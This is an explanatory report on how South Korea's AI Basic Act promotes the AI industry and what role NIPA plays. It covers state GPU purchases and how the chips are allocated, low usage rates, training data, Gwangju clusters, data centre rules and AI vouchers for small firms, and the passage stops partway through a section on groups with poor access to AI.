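# NIPA and the industry-promotion provisions of South Korea's AI Basic Act

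## What the AI Basic Act orders and how the work reaches NIPA

South Korea's AI Basic Act, the country's general statute on artificial intelligence, came into force on 22 January 2026. It requires the government to build up a domestic AI industry and to make AI safe and trustworthy. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) is responsible for the Act. South Korean ministries leave much of the day-to-day running of support schemes to public agencies. The National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA), one of the agencies under MSIT, runs programmes for IT and AI companies.

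NIPA and the National Information Society Agency (NIA) are separate public bodies. They are easy to confuse in Korean as well as in English, since both Korean names end in *jinheungwon*, roughly "promotion institute". The difference matters because MSIT has already given NIA a formal role under the Act, while NIPA's role is much harder to determine.

### From 19 bills to one Act

The Act's full English title is the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and the Establishment of Trust. "Basic" and "framework" both translate the Korean *gibonbeop*, so the "AI Framework Act" in many English-language articles is the same statute. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from a research center at Georgetown University, uses "framework", following official Korean guidelines, but its translator notes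 that "basic act" would be more literal.

Members of the 22nd National Assembly introduced 19 separate AI bills. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a client note from a Seoul law firm, lists the sponsors: five bills came from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two from both sides together. The Assembly merged all 19 and passed the result on 26 December 2024. Choi, in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, notes that support was overwhelming in both camps, despite the turmoil over President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law and impeachment. The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025 as Act No. 20676, and ministries and businesses then had a year to prepare. (CSET gives January 2025 as the month of passage, which is really the month of promulgation.)

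The promotion provisions make up the third of the Act's six chapters. In the current article list from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), Articles 13 to 15 cover research, technical standards and training data. Articles 16 to 22-3 cover the adoption of AI, small firms, start-ups, skilled people, overseas expansion and research institutes. Articles 23 to 25 cover clusters, test sites and data centres, and Article 26 provides for an industry association. Articles 27 to 36 contain the trust provisions, which include ethics principles, certification, and transparency and safety duties. Extra duties apply to high-impact AI, which is AI in listed fields such as health care, hiring or lending where it can seriously affect life, safety or basic rights.

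The trust half of the Act puts duties on companies. For example, a firm must tell users in advance that a service runs on generative AI or face a fine of up to 30 million won, though MSIT is holding back fines for at least the first year. The promotion half mostly instructs or permits the state to act, so a company cannot learn from it how much support it will get or where to apply. Shin & Kim made much the same point when the Act passed, saying that it set out policies for the government to pursue but that their concrete content was still missing. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, instead criticizes the Act's research and development mandates as too rigid. Both criticisms can be right, because a statute can commit the state to particular kinds of support and still leave open who delivers them and with what money.

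### The amendment of January 2026

The National Assembly changed the promotion half before it had started to apply. It passed an amendment on 30 December 2025, and the government promulgated it on 20 January 2026 as Act No. 21311, two days before the original Act took effect. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) explains why the amendment has two starting dates. Changes that needed no further rules, among them a reorganised National AI Strategy Committee and support for specialists, began on 22 January 2026. The rest had to wait for a revised enforcement decree (the presidential decree that fills in the Act's details) and began on 21 July 2026. The main July provisions are these:

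- Article 16(3) requires state bodies to give AI products and services priority consideration when they buy goods or commission services.
- Article 17-2 allows the state and local governments to pay some or all of the cost of AI products for people who have difficulty using them.
- Article 18(3) allows ministries to support AI start-ups through the government's venture fund of funds, which invests in other venture funds.
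- Article 22-2 allows universities, companies and others to set up AI research institutes with the minister's permission.

Two of the four only permit spending. A ministry that never touched the fund of funds would break no rule.

MSIT published the draft revised decree on 21 May 2026 and took comments until 19 June. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) reports that the government approved the decree on 14 July. Shin & Kim's account describes the May draft. MLex's summary of the approved text also covers procurement, cost support and start-ups, so a large change between the two versions is unlikely, though the wording may differ.

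### Who sets the direction

The National AI Strategy Committee, which the President chairs, sits above MSIT. President Lee Jae-myung's government set it up by presidential decree on 4 September 2025 to replace the National AI Committee, which dated from September 2024 and mostly gave advice. The new committee decides long-term strategy, coordinates AI policies and projects across ministries, and checks whether ministries have carried them out. According to Shin & Kim's *‘AI 컨트롤타워’ 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025), the change also raised the membership from 45 to 50 and the number of vice-chairs from one to three, and made the private-sector vice-chair a full-time post. A council of chief AI officers, drawn from vice-ministers and deputy mayors, sits beneath the committee.

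That committee was set up under a stand-alone regulation before it came under the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, the President signed the Act's first enforcement decree, Presidential Decree No. 36053, on 21 January 2026. The decree repealed the regulation and turned the existing committee into the one that Article 7 of the Act calls for.

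Article 6 requires MSIT's minister to draw up a master plan for AI every three years together with other ministries. The first, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), appeared in February 2026 under the names of the committee and MSIT and covers 2026 to 2028. Work began well before the Act took effect. The committee set the direction at its launch on 8 September 2025, held about a hundred meetings over three months, and had a draft by November. The plan has three policy axes: an ecosystem for AI innovation, a nationwide shift to AI, and a Korean contribution to a global "AI basic society". These are divided into 12 strategic fields. Several fields, such as computing infrastructure (the "AI highway"), skilled people, and AI adoption in industry, public services and the regions, closely match the Act's promotion articles. Defence is also a field, although the Act does not apply to AI that serves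 only defence or national security.

The committee is dealing with that mismatch by other means. At its third plenary on 6 November 2026, it decided that ministries should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, with separate legislation for defence and security (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). A working group had already begun turning proposals for further amendments to the Act into draft articles in September, with AI agents and physical AI (robots and other machines) among the new topics (이, 2026, *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*). Article numbers may therefore change and are worth checking against the current text.

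NIA provides research and drafting support for all this. MSIT designated it as the AI Policy Center under Article 11 on 29 April 2026, and the center opened on 30 June. The center is part of NIA's AI policy office, which has 59 people in five teams, according to 강 (2026), in *인공지능정책센터 출범…AI 정책·기술 지원 맡는다*. It helps to prepare the master plan, measures how AI affects the economy and jobs, follows policy abroad, and supports work on the decree and guidelines. According to 한 (2026), in *[현장] AI G3 이끌 싱크탱크 첫발…NIA '인공지능정책센터' 출범*, the center also advises on the design, budgets and management of public-sector AI projects. This role has more bearing on industry support, because it lets NIA shape a programme long before any agency invites applications.

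### What NIPA is

NIPA was established under an older law, the ICT industry promotion act of May 2009. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) lists the act's articles, including a section on the agency. Article 26 establishes NIPA, Article 27 covers its projects and Article 28 covers its finances. Article 29 provides for MSIT to guide and supervise its business. Article 31 applies the Civil Act to NIPA with the necessary changes, which suggests that NIPA is a legal person separate from the ministry and can hold money and sign agreements in its own name.

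The National Assembly also oversees NIPA. *국정감사 업무보고하는 박윤규 정보통신산업진흥원장* (이, 2026) shows the agency's president, Park Yun-kyu, reporting on its work to the Assembly's science and ICT committee during the annual audit on 15 October 2026. NIPA's current budget and staff numbers are on ALIO, the government's disclosure site for public institutions. Readers could learn little about the AI Basic Act from a total alone, because NIPA had been supporting the wider IT industry for well over a decade before the Act existed.

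### From an article to a call for applicants

In the textbook case, a promotion task passes through six stages on its way to a firm.

1. **The Act.** The National Assembly lays down a duty or a power in general terms, such as support for start-ups in Article 18.
2. **The enforcement decree.** MSIT drafts the details and opens them to public comment, the cabinet approves them and the President signs. For the first decree the comment period ran from 12 November to 22 December 2025.
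3. **The ministerial notice.** MSIT settles finer points in a notice (*gosi*), which it can change without going back to the cabinet. Drafts of two notices and five guidelines accompanied the first draft decree.
4. **Entrustment or designation.** Under entrustment, the ministry hands one of its own statutory tasks to a named outside body. Under designation, it gives a body a status that the Act has created, as it did when it made NIA the AI Policy Center.
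5. **The yearly budget.** The National Assembly votes the money, with a constitutional deadline of 2 December for the following year. Article 37 of the Act concerns the expansion of funding for the AI industry, but no article replaces the annual vote.
6. **The call.** The agency announces the scheme, states who may apply and by when, selects applicants and signs agreements with them.

The first three stages determine what the state may do and for whom, and they can take more than a year. The fifth stage happens every year, so a programme with a secure basis in the statute can still shrink or end in December.

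In practice, programmes often skip stages. For start-up investment, for example, the May 2026 draft decree has a ministry consult the minister for small firms and start-ups and then ask Korea Venture Investment, the public company that manages the fund of funds, to draw up an AI investment plan. Because the decree names the company, no separate entrustment is needed. For public procurement, the draft similarly gives the industry association KOSA the job of confirming that a product uses AI.

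The government allocated its computing power differently, by choosing among ministries' own projects. At the end of March 2026, a meeting of science and technology ministers selected 52 projects from 25 ministries and agencies to share 2,832 of the government's graphics processors, according to Shin & Kim's *국가 인공지능 혁신의 마중물, 국가 인공지능 사업 52개 과제 선정* (2026).

Funding can also come before the legal provision it appears to implement. In August 2026 MSIT and NIA released 29 sets of AI training data, which Shin & Kim's *「독자 AI 파운데이션 모델」 프로젝트로 확보한 AI 학습용 데이터 29종 본격 개방* (2026) traces to 15 billion won from the 2025 budget. The programme fits the purpose of the Act's article on training data very well, but that article was not yet in force in 2025, so it cannot have been the original authority for the spending. The same caution applies to any NIPA scheme that began before 2026 and now looks like a product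 of the Act.

### Does the Act's machinery name NIPA?

If NIPA does hold tasks under the AI Basic Act, it most likely received them through Article 39, "Delegation of authority and entrustment of tasks". In Korean administrative law, delegation passes a power to a lower office or another public authority, while entrustment passes a task to a body outside the administration. NIPA would fall under entrustment. Statutes usually leave the choice of body to the decree, which can name one outright or list several candidates and let the minister choose among them by notice. The claim that "NIPA implements the AI Basic Act" therefore needs support from either the entrustment article of the decree in force since 21 July 2026 or an MSIT notice under that article.

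The public summaries of the decree do not provide that proof. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a press release on the first draft, mentions the AI Safety Institute, the AI Policy Center and a dedicated agency for AI clusters, but not NIPA. Shin & Kim's note on the May 2026 draft names KOSA and Korea Venture Investment but does not mention NIPA either.

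Little can be concluded from this, because both texts are digests of drafts for a business audience, and a digest would typically leave out an administrative detail like an entrustment clause. The "dedicated agency" for clusters could be NIPA, since the release doesn't name the agency. NIPA's entrustment is therefore unconfirmed. It may hold several tasks under the Act or none, and assuming that it handles the promotion articles because its name contains "industry promotion" would be a guess.

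NIPA can run AI programmes without an entrustment. Its founding statute has its own provisions on the agency's projects and finances, and MSIT can assign it a scheme for a single budget year. The difference matters a great deal for judging the Act, though an applicant would hardly notice it because the form and the money look the same. An entrusted task stays with the agency until MSIT changes the decree or the notice, and its results count as results of the Act. A yearly assignment can lapse with its budget line, and it might well have existed without the Act.

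The quickest way to check a single programme is to look at its call for applicants, where Korean agencies often cite the statute behind it. A reference to Article 39, or to an MSIT notice under it, would show that the work was assigned to NIPA under the AI Basic Act. A reference to Article 17 alone would show only that the programme serves the Act's policy on small firms. If the call cites only the ICT industry promotion act, NIPA is probably acting under its own statute.

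### Who delivers each promotion article

Where a source identifies the body responsible for a promotion article, that body is not NIPA. The decree numbers for Articles 16 to 22-2 come from the May 2026 draft, and those for Articles 23 and 24 come from the November 2025 draft.

| Promotion article | Who delivers it | Legal basis for that role | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 14, 17, 21, 22: research, standards, small firms, skilled people, overseas expansion | The government; agency unconfirmed | The articles themselves; any entrustment under Article 39 is unconfirmed | Shin & Kim |
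| 15: training data | MSIT and NIA, which released data on the AI Hub website | Unconfirmed; the money came from the 2025 budget | Shin & Kim |
| 16(3): priority in public purchasing | KOSA confirms products; MSIT can add others by notice | Decree, Article 15(4) | Shin & Kim |
| 17-2: help with the cost of AI products | The state and local governments | Article 17-2; decree, Article 15-2 | Shin & Kim |
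| 18(3): start-up investment | Korea Venture Investment, at a ministry's request | Decree, Article 15-3 | Shin & Kim |
| 22-2: AI research institutes | Universities, companies and others, with MSIT's permission | Decree, Articles 16-2 to 16-4 | Shin & Kim |
| 23: AI clusters | A dedicated agency; name unconfirmed | Designation under the decree, Articles 17 to 19 | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| 24: test sites | Unconfirmed | Decree, Articles 17 to 19 | Ministry of Science and ICT |
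| 25: data centres | The government; agency unconfirmed | Article 25 | Shin & Kim |
| 26: industry association | KOSA | Statutory association under Article 26 | Shin & Kim |
| No article confirmed | NIPA | ICT industry promotion act, Articles 26 to 31 | Ministry of Science and ICT |

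## Supplying computing power, training data and test sites

NIPA's work is most visible in the government's supply of GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI models, but the legal basis for this work is less clear. None of the article titles in the Act's promotion chapter mentions computing power. Article 25, on data centres, comes closest, and support for research (Article 13) or adoption (Article 16) could plausibly include computing time. According to the Ministry of Science and ICT's summary of the November 2025 draft decree, Articles 11 to 16 of the decree set out the scope of support for research, training data and adoption, but the summary gives no criteria for allocating GPUs. Those criteria appear in calls for applicants and in ministers' decisions, so they can change from one round to the next.

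### Buying the chips

The government contributes to the cost of buying GPUs, while cloud companies order them, install them in their own data centres and run them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NHN, Naver Cloud, Kakao, and Coupang Join Bidding for '10,000 GPU Operation'*. The government uses most of the GPUs as a cloud service, and each company keeps the rest for its own business.

The supplementary budget of May 2025 funded the first purchase. Four groups bid in June. The ministry spent about a month on proposal reviews and site inspections, according to the OECD's policy database, and chose Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao. The fourth bidder, Coupang according to industry accounts, was not chosen. In 2026 the ministry opened the competition to foreign firms (최, 2026, *'블랙웰' 넘어 '베라루빈'까지... 정부, 2조원 규모 GPU 인프라 강화사업 공고*), but all three winners were Korean.

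NIPA and MSIT together reviewed the bids and inspected the sites for that second choice, according to 최 (2026) in *2조원 규모 정부 GPU 사업 우선협상대상자에 삼성SDS·네이버클라우드·엘리스그룹*. NIPA also signs the agreements with the operators. Naver Cloud's agreement of 24 June 2026 lets the company keep 1,576 of its 4,120 GPUs, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Secures Rights to Use 1,576 GPUs in Government Project*.

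The table compares the two purchases. The 2025 total is the sum of the company figures in The Asia Business Daily's *Naver, Kakao, and NHN to Secure GPUs with 1.5 Trillion Won Budget*. The 2026 total comes from 최 (2026), *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*. The state's portion comes from NIPA's November briefing, as reported in 최 (2026), *박윤규 NIPA 원장 "모두의 AI, 산업 플랫폼으로"⋯KTX 예매 등 AI 에이전트 연계*.

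| | 2025 purchase | 2026 purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 1.46 trillion won | About 2 trillion won |
| Operators | Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud, Kakao | Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS, Elice Group |
| GPUs in total | 13,136 | About 10,000 |
| GPUs for the state | 10,456 (2,296 H200 and 8,160 B200) | 6,376 (4,360 B300 and 2,016 Vera Rubin) |
| State's portion | About 80% | About 64% |

The state's share fell noticeably, including at Naver Cloud, which kept a quarter of its chips in 2025 and 38% in 2026. The state may have accepted a smaller share to get Nvidia's newest hardware on a fixed budget. A headline figure such as "10,000 GPUs" overstates what outside developers can apply for.

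Chips can also arrive late. In August 2025 MSIT, NIPA and the three cloud companies formed a working group, which planned to open applications in November (The Asia Business Daily's *Baek Kyunghoon*), but the first call came out on 22 December. Part of the hardware had reached the country by 1 December, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Initial Batch of Nvidia GPUs Arrives in Korea* (2025). By the end of December Kakao had installed 255 servers, 84% of its total, and planned to start a trial service on 2 January (Kakao, 2025). But NHN Cloud, which held 6,120 of the state's chips, well over half, began supplying users only on 1 April 2026, when its new data centre started up (DigitalToday). Most of the computing power therefore arrived about eleven months after the budget.

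The second purchase is on a similar schedule, with B300 service due in January 2027 and Vera Rubin service in March and June, according to *정부, 내년 첨단 GPU 1.6만장 푼다…저활용 물량 회수·재배분* (이, 2026). Relying on one supplier is another risk. When doubts arose over whether Jensen Huang would stay as Nvidia's chief executive, NIPA asked the company whether it would still deliver. NIPA's president said Nvidia had confirmed the projects in the 2026 and 2027 budgets.

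### Who gets computing time

NIPA plans to divide the state's 16,832 GPUs among the Korean foundation-model programme, the national AI projects, and open calls for industry, universities and research institutes. A small company can apply directly only through the open calls.

The first open call ran until 28 January 2026 and offered 4,336 chips (The Asia Business Daily), about 41% of the state's portion at the time. A rolling call for idle chips followed on 1 April. *「첨단 GPU 활용 지원 사업」*, the guide to that call, requires industry applicants to be no larger than a small or medium-sized firm, though the category also includes private hospitals and laboratories. The lead researcher downloads the forms from the National AI Computing Resource Support Portal, submits a project plan there and gets the result by email. The portal takes applications only while there are idle chips. KAIT, an ICT industry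 association, answers questions about the programme, and NIPA handles other enquiries.

NIPA's *「첨단 GPU 활용 지원 사업」* (2026) bans users from running a commercial service on the GPUs it supplies, doing work for outside clients, mining cryptocurrency and subletting. A start-up can therefore develop a product on state GPUs but must find other computing power once it has paying customers. The notice also bans programs that only raise a GPU's measured usage, which users have a motive to run because a project with low usage can lose its GPUs.

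NIPA tested the new B300s with this group in autumn 2026. It offered 480 chips free for 43 days, in blocks of 8 to 32 per project (최, 2026, *최신 엔비디아 B300 GPU 480장 산·학·연에 '첫' 지원*). That is enough for 15 to 60 projects.

### The 52 national AI projects

The national AI projects belong to ministries, so a company reaches these GPUs through the ministry in charge. For 2026, 28 ministries and agencies submitted 121 applications. Shin & Kim describe the selection:

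1. Experts and a screening committee carried out a preliminary review.
2. A coordinating committee examined the projects, partly through interviews with experts on each one.
3. A meeting of science and technology ministers approved the final list on 30 and 31 March.

The selection criteria were a project's strategic importance to the country, its likely technical and social effects, and whether the government needed to lead it. The 52 chosen projects share 2,832 GPUs, about 28% of the roughly 10,000 then available.

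The success rate was 43% (52 of 121 proposals), but 25 of the 28 ministries got at least one project. Good proposals may have come from across the ministries, or the committees may have been reluctant to leave any ministry without a project.

The average award across the 52 projects was 54.5 GPUs (2,832 in total), or about seven eight-GPU servers, but the awards were very uneven. The industry ministry's self-driving model got 304, MSIT's foundation models for particular industries got 256, and a start-up project of the Ministry of SMEs and Startups got 200. Together, these three awards make up 27% of the total. Shin & Kim list seven projects with a combined 1,096 GPUs, which leaves an average of fewer than 39 for the other 45.

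Companies must win a further competition to receive GPUs. The OECD's *GPU provision measures under the National AI Project* (2026) says the Ministry of SMEs and Startups passes on 264 GPUs free of charge through NHN Cloud, with 200 for start-ups and 64 for manufacturing AI. Firms applied in April and May. The 43% rate does not indicate their chances, which depended on how many others applied to the ministry.

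### Korean foundation models

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other developers can adapt. MSIT planned in September 2025 to have an advanced Korean one by 2027, according to Shin & Kim's *과기정통부, 「AI 핵심 프로젝트 TF」 발대식 개최* (2025). Five teams took part in the first stage of the programme. It had four teams by August 2026, including LG AI Research, and they began using NHN Cloud's GPUs that month, during the second evaluation (The Asia Business Daily's *NHN Cloud*).

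NIPA's confirmed role is allocating chips. This gives it some influence over the contest, because a team's computing power limits the size of the model it can train and the number of experiments it can run.

### Idle chips

When the ministers chose the 52 projects, MSIT promised to check usage every month. It would take chips back from projects that fell short of their plans or used the chips for other purposes, and it would give short-term users the chips of projects that started late. In November 2026 NIPA announced a more specific rule for the 2027 allocation. According to 최's account of the briefing, a project that uses 20% or less of its GPU capacity in each of its first two months must submit a plan for using it better. If usage stays low, the project's members must explain why in a review, and NIPA can then reassign the chips. In 이's account, two months below 20% lead straight to the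 explanation and review.

Twenty percent is a low bar. A project could leave its chips idle three-quarters of the time and keep them all.

The available figures suggest that idle capacity is a problem. Only 51.8% of 10,104 allocated GPUs were in use in September, according to Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused*, which cites the Korean news agency Newsis and its industry sources. That would leave nearly 4,900 chips unused across 215 projects, even though MSIT was supposed to have been checking for five months. The evidence is second-hand, and the total number of allocated GPUs is 352 below the number NIPA gave in November. The significance of the 51.8% figure also depends on whether "in use" means running at one moment or over a whole month.

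Usage is better documented for a separate, much smaller scheme in which the government rents GPUs from private cloud companies. Kim Woo-young, a member of the National Assembly's science and ICT committee, obtained the figures from MSIT and NIPA. *정부 지원 GPU 70%, 가동률 50% 미만…AI 자원 관리 공백* (남 and 한, 2026) reports that 443 of the 620 GPUs allocated in 2025 (71.5%) ran at less than half of capacity, as did 350 of 478 (73.2%) in 2026. Only 36 GPUs in 2025 and 44 in 2026 reached 80%.

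MSIT replied that usage varies a lot with the work, so a single figure proves little, and that it had already allocated every GPU the state had bought. The first point is partly fair, because usage falls when researchers prepare data or study results between training runs. But the ministry did not explain how it calculates the usage rate, which makes its defence hard to check. The second point does not answer the criticism, because an allocated GPU can still sit idle.

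A shortage of skilled staff is a likely cause. Training on dozens of GPUs takes people who can split a job across machines and schedule it, and small firms and university laboratories often lack them. In a 2023 survey by the Software Policy & Research Institute that 남 and 한 cite, Korean AI companies rated the difficulty of finding AI staff at 4.25 out of 5 and the lack of computing infrastructure at 3.62. If staffing is still the bigger difficulty, buying more chips will not by itself produce more trained models. NIPA now plans to favour applicants that already have data and operating staff. That should raise usage, but it will probably disadvantage new firms that need the most help.

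The government also supports Korean-made NPUs, which are chips built specifically for AI and used mostly to run models that are already trained. Of the 201 NPUs it allocated in 2025, only 26 had reached the stage of serving a model to users. MSIT and NIPA run separate calls for GPUs and NPUs and keep no record of GPU users who could switch to NPUs.

Funding for AI computing is growing faster than the evidence that users can make use of the added capacity. MSIT's draft budget for 2027 raises the line for AI computing resources from 2.08 trillion won to 3.85 trillion, an increase of 85%. The state is also opening a second channel. *정부, 민간 AIDC서 GPU서비스 직접 조달…공공 클라우드 개방 가속* (최, 2026) reports that the interior ministry's data centre in Daegu will get GPU service directly from Samsung SDS over a dedicated line. The two channels could compete for the same suppliers.

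### The national AI computing centre

The longer-term plan is a purpose-built centre in Haenam, in the south-west. A special-purpose company that includes a Samsung SDS consortium was founded in June 2026. 이 reports that construction began in August and that service should start at the end of 2028. Until then the state will depend on the cloud companies' buildings.

NVIDIA (2025) put the government's plan at more than 50,000 GPUs across this centre, NHN Cloud, Kakao and Naver Cloud. The two purchases so far come to about 23,000, including the companies' own portions. In September 2025, MSIT set a target of at least 200,000 GPUs by 2030, which may include chips that private groups buy for themselves. NIPA's role in the centre is unclear. The special-purpose company is responsible for building it, and some people in the region want the Gwangju agency AICA to run it.

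### Training data

Article 15 of the Act covers policy on training data. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* describes support for projects that create data and for projects that give others access to it, two jobs that different people do in practice.

In August 2026, for example, NIA and MSIT opened 29 datasets to everyone on the AI Hub website after quality checks. The five foundation-model teams had decided what data they needed and built it with state money. According to Shin & Kim, the release contains about 35 million items, including text for basic training, images and speech, and examples for testing a model's safety. The data total roughly 1.56 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

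In theory, that is enough data to train a model with 70 to 80 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), at about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers often use many more tokens per parameter, so a company building a competitive model would use the release to supplement other data.

A developer would therefore ask NIPA about chips and look to NIA for data. This division is a working arrangement and may change. NIA's president, Kim Hyung-chul, said in an interview that the agency should take on necessary work that only it can do, even when nobody has assigned it (최, 2026, *김형철 한국지능정보사회진흥원(NIA)원장 “AI 강국 아키텍트 넘어 결과 격차 없는 기본사회 구현해야*). He also wants standards for the live data that robots and AI agents will produce, where NIPA's industry programmes could easily overlap with NIA's.

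Public datasets can also go unused. Teams built these for their own development plans, and other companies may need different material or formats. Download numbers, and especially the number of products that firms have trained on the data, would be much better evidence of use than the size of the release. MSIT also plans to link public and private data platforms into one national platform, which would at least make the data easier to find.

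### Clusters and test sites in Gwangju

Article 23 lets the government designate and support AI clusters, where AI companies and shared facilities are located together. Article 24 covers test sites, where developers can try their products. Articles 17 to 19 of the November 2025 draft decree set the procedure for designating a cluster, the standards for the dedicated agency that supports it, and the rules for building test sites and opening them to users.

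Gwangju had most of this years before the Act. In 2020 the city created the AI Industry Cluster Agency (AICA) to manage its cluster and deal with MSIT. 김 (2026), in *제4대 AICA 단장 “누가 올까” 관심…2단계·AI반도체·독립기관 등 현안 산적*, reports that the first phase cost 426.5 billion won and built a data centre and test equipment. A second phase of 455.7 billion won is meant to expand the use of AI across the city.

Outside companies can use the facilities. AICA's tenant notice of November 2025 lists a data centre with 88.5 petaflops of computing power and 107 petabytes of storage, a large driving simulator for self-driving cars, and a place to test Korean AI chips. A firm that wants space in the start-up building applies to AICA. A Gwangju developer therefore has two public sources of computing power, AICA's data centre and the GPUs that NIPA allocates, and applies for each separately.

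AICA resembles the dedicated agency in the draft decree, but its legal position is weak. It is a unit of GICON, the city's agency for the ICT and cultural industries, and city councillors have called for its independence for about three years. Its third director left at the end of July 2026, when AICA was already working on the second phase. The merger of Gwangju with South Jeolla province has also enlarged the area AICA may have to serve. Designation under Article 23 could give it national status but would not settle who controls its staff and budget.

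NIPA has worked with AICA before. AICA's *2021년 AI 창업 경진대회 공모안내서* (2021), the notice for a start-up contest, lists NIPA, MSIT and the city as hosts of the event, which AICA ran. That cooperation five years ago does not make NIPA the dedicated agency now.

### Data centres and the special act

Article 25 of the AI Basic Act provides for policy on AI data centres. On 7 May 2026 the National Assembly passed a separate law, the special act on the AI data centre industry, which adds the practical tools and takes effect on 10 March 2027. The special act takes its definition of an AI data centre from Article 25(1), according to Shin & Kim, and leaves the size requirements to a decree.

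MSIT published the draft decree on 20 November 2026 and is taking comments until 30 December. 박 (2026), in *비수도권 50MW 이하 AIDC 전력평가 면제...지원 기준 구체화*, sets out the tests a data centre must meet:

- Its total design power may be at most 1.5 times the power of its computing equipment, which limits how much goes to cooling and other overheads.
- Its AI equipment must draw at least 250 kilowatts and make up at least half of the computing load, or draw at least 5 megawatts whatever the proportion.

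A site with 20 megawatts of computing equipment would therefore meet the size test even if only a quarter of it were used for AI. Operators that rent out space for other companies' AI servers can also qualify.

The main benefits concern permits and electricity. An operator can send all its permit documents to MSIT, which has seven days to pass them to the other authorities. Those authorities have ten days to reply, and MSIT then has up to 30 days for its review before the National AI Strategy Committee decides. If an authority misses its deadline, the process can continue with the documents already submitted. These time limits don't cover the time the authorities take to issue the permits after the committee's decision.

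Outside the capital region, data centres with a contracted supply of up to 50 megawatts would be exempt from the power-grid impact assessment. This gives operators an incentive to register sites just to hold the exemption. The draft requires operators to name a construction date within a year of registering, though MSIT says it may need further legislation if speculative registrations continue. Local governments will also be able to apply for special data-centre zones, and MSIT will have 90 days to review each application before it goes to the committee.

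All of this helps companies that build data centres. AI developers would benefit later from more computing capacity and perhaps lower prices, but they would still have to apply to NIPA or a ministry for state-funded computing time.

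## Helping small firms buy AI and sell it to the state

Most small companies will buy AI from another company rather than train a model on a government GPU, and they need help paying for it. Article 16 of the Act supports the adoption of AI by companies and public bodies, and Article 17 gives small and medium-sized firms priority in the government's AI support. Article 17-2 lets the state help with the cost of AI for people who have difficulty using it, and Article 18 covers start-ups. Separate programmes provide the money.

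The main programme for AI adoption is a set of vouchers that MSIT has offered since 2019, well before the Act. Companies that sell AI have received preference in public purchasing since July 2026.

### Four kinds of voucher

A voucher is a grant that a company can spend only on approved AI, data or cloud services. "AX" is Korean shorthand for a company's shift to AI. The 2026 project numbers and budgets are from Digital Today's report on a 19 March ministry briefing, and the data voucher limits are from the official call, 과학기술정보통신부's *2026년 데이터바우처 지원사업 수요기업 모집 공고* (2026).

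| Voucher | Main applicants | Planned projects | Budget | Grant per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Small merchants, small and mid-sized firms, medical institutions | 130 | 25.2 billion won | Up to 200 million won |
| Data | Small firms, future founders, research and university teams | 120 | 7.2 billion won | Up to 45 million won, or 75 million on condition of opening the data |
| Cloud | Small and medium-sized firms | 60 | 4.1 billion won | About 68 million won on average |
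| AX one-stop | Small and mid-sized firms | 20 | 26.0 billion won | About 1.3 billion won |

Together the vouchers come to 330 projects and 62.5 billion won, about 0.6% of the 9.9 trillion won the government budgeted for AI in 2026. South Korea has millions of small businesses, so the vouchers can show what AI does for a few of them but can hardly spread AI through the economy.

The 20 one-stop projects receive 42% of the money, and mid-sized firms can compete for them. That fits poorly with Article 17's priority for small firms, unless the selection favours smaller applicants. The AI voucher fits the article's purpose better. Its budget allows about 194 million won per project, so MSIT seems to expect most winners to receive close to the maximum.

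NIPA runs the AI and one-stop vouchers with MSIT, while the Korea Data Agency (K-DATA) runs the data voucher. A firm that needs both software and data may therefore have to deal with two agencies. The one-stop voucher avoids this by covering model development, cloud services and data in a single grant, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fasoo AI Selected as Solution Provider for AI Innovation One-Stop Voucher Program*.

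### Finding a supplier and paying the bill

NIPA and MSIT choose the suppliers as well as the users. The data company Crowdworks became an AI voucher supplier for the second year running in 2026 and offers two products, according to Digital Today. The call for a related NIPA voucher, worth up to 100 million won for firms that want to sell abroad, describes the procedure most clearly. Under 과학기술정보통신부's *2026년도 디지털 혁신기업 글로벌 성장 바우처 지원 사업* (2026), the user picks a Korean supplier from an existing pool and the two then apply together. Small firms don't have to search the whole market this way. But suppliers also have a strong reason to recruit applicants, so who applies could depend as much on good salesmanship as on a firm's need for AI.

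The announcements of the AI voucher give its maximum, 200 million won, but not the share that the user must pay. Suppose the share is 20% and a parts maker with 50 employees orders a document-search system. If the system costs 250 million won, the voucher pays 200 million and the firm pays 50 million. If it costs 300 million won, 80% would be 240 million, but the voucher is capped at 200 million, so the firm pays 100 million, a third of the price. Applicants should therefore check both the maximum and the percentage before they agree on a price.

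The 2026 AI voucher runs from May to late November. If the parts maker's system costs 5 million won a month to run, the firm would pay 60 million won the following year, more than it paid towards the 250-million-won system itself.

NIPA also helps match AI suppliers with buyers without giving a grant. KOSA runs the K-AI Partnership, a group of more than 260 companies and institutions that began in April 2026 with support from MSIT and NIPA. One subcommittee has collected problems from more than 700 companies that want to use AI and looks for suppliers to solve them. At an event on 24 November, 80 suppliers and users held one-to-one meetings, according to *GPU·AI 모델 다음은 '현장'…정부·기업, AX 실증 속도* (김, 2026). The subcommittee plans monthly meetings by industry in 2027 and wants to help firms run their systems after installation, which small companies find especially hard.

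### People with poor access to AI

The Act has a category for people who have difficulty using AI products and services, and it requires the government to hear them when it makes policy. Asia Business Daily's *Amendment to AI Framework Act Enforcement Decree Prepared* lists the groups in the May 2026 draft of the amended decree:

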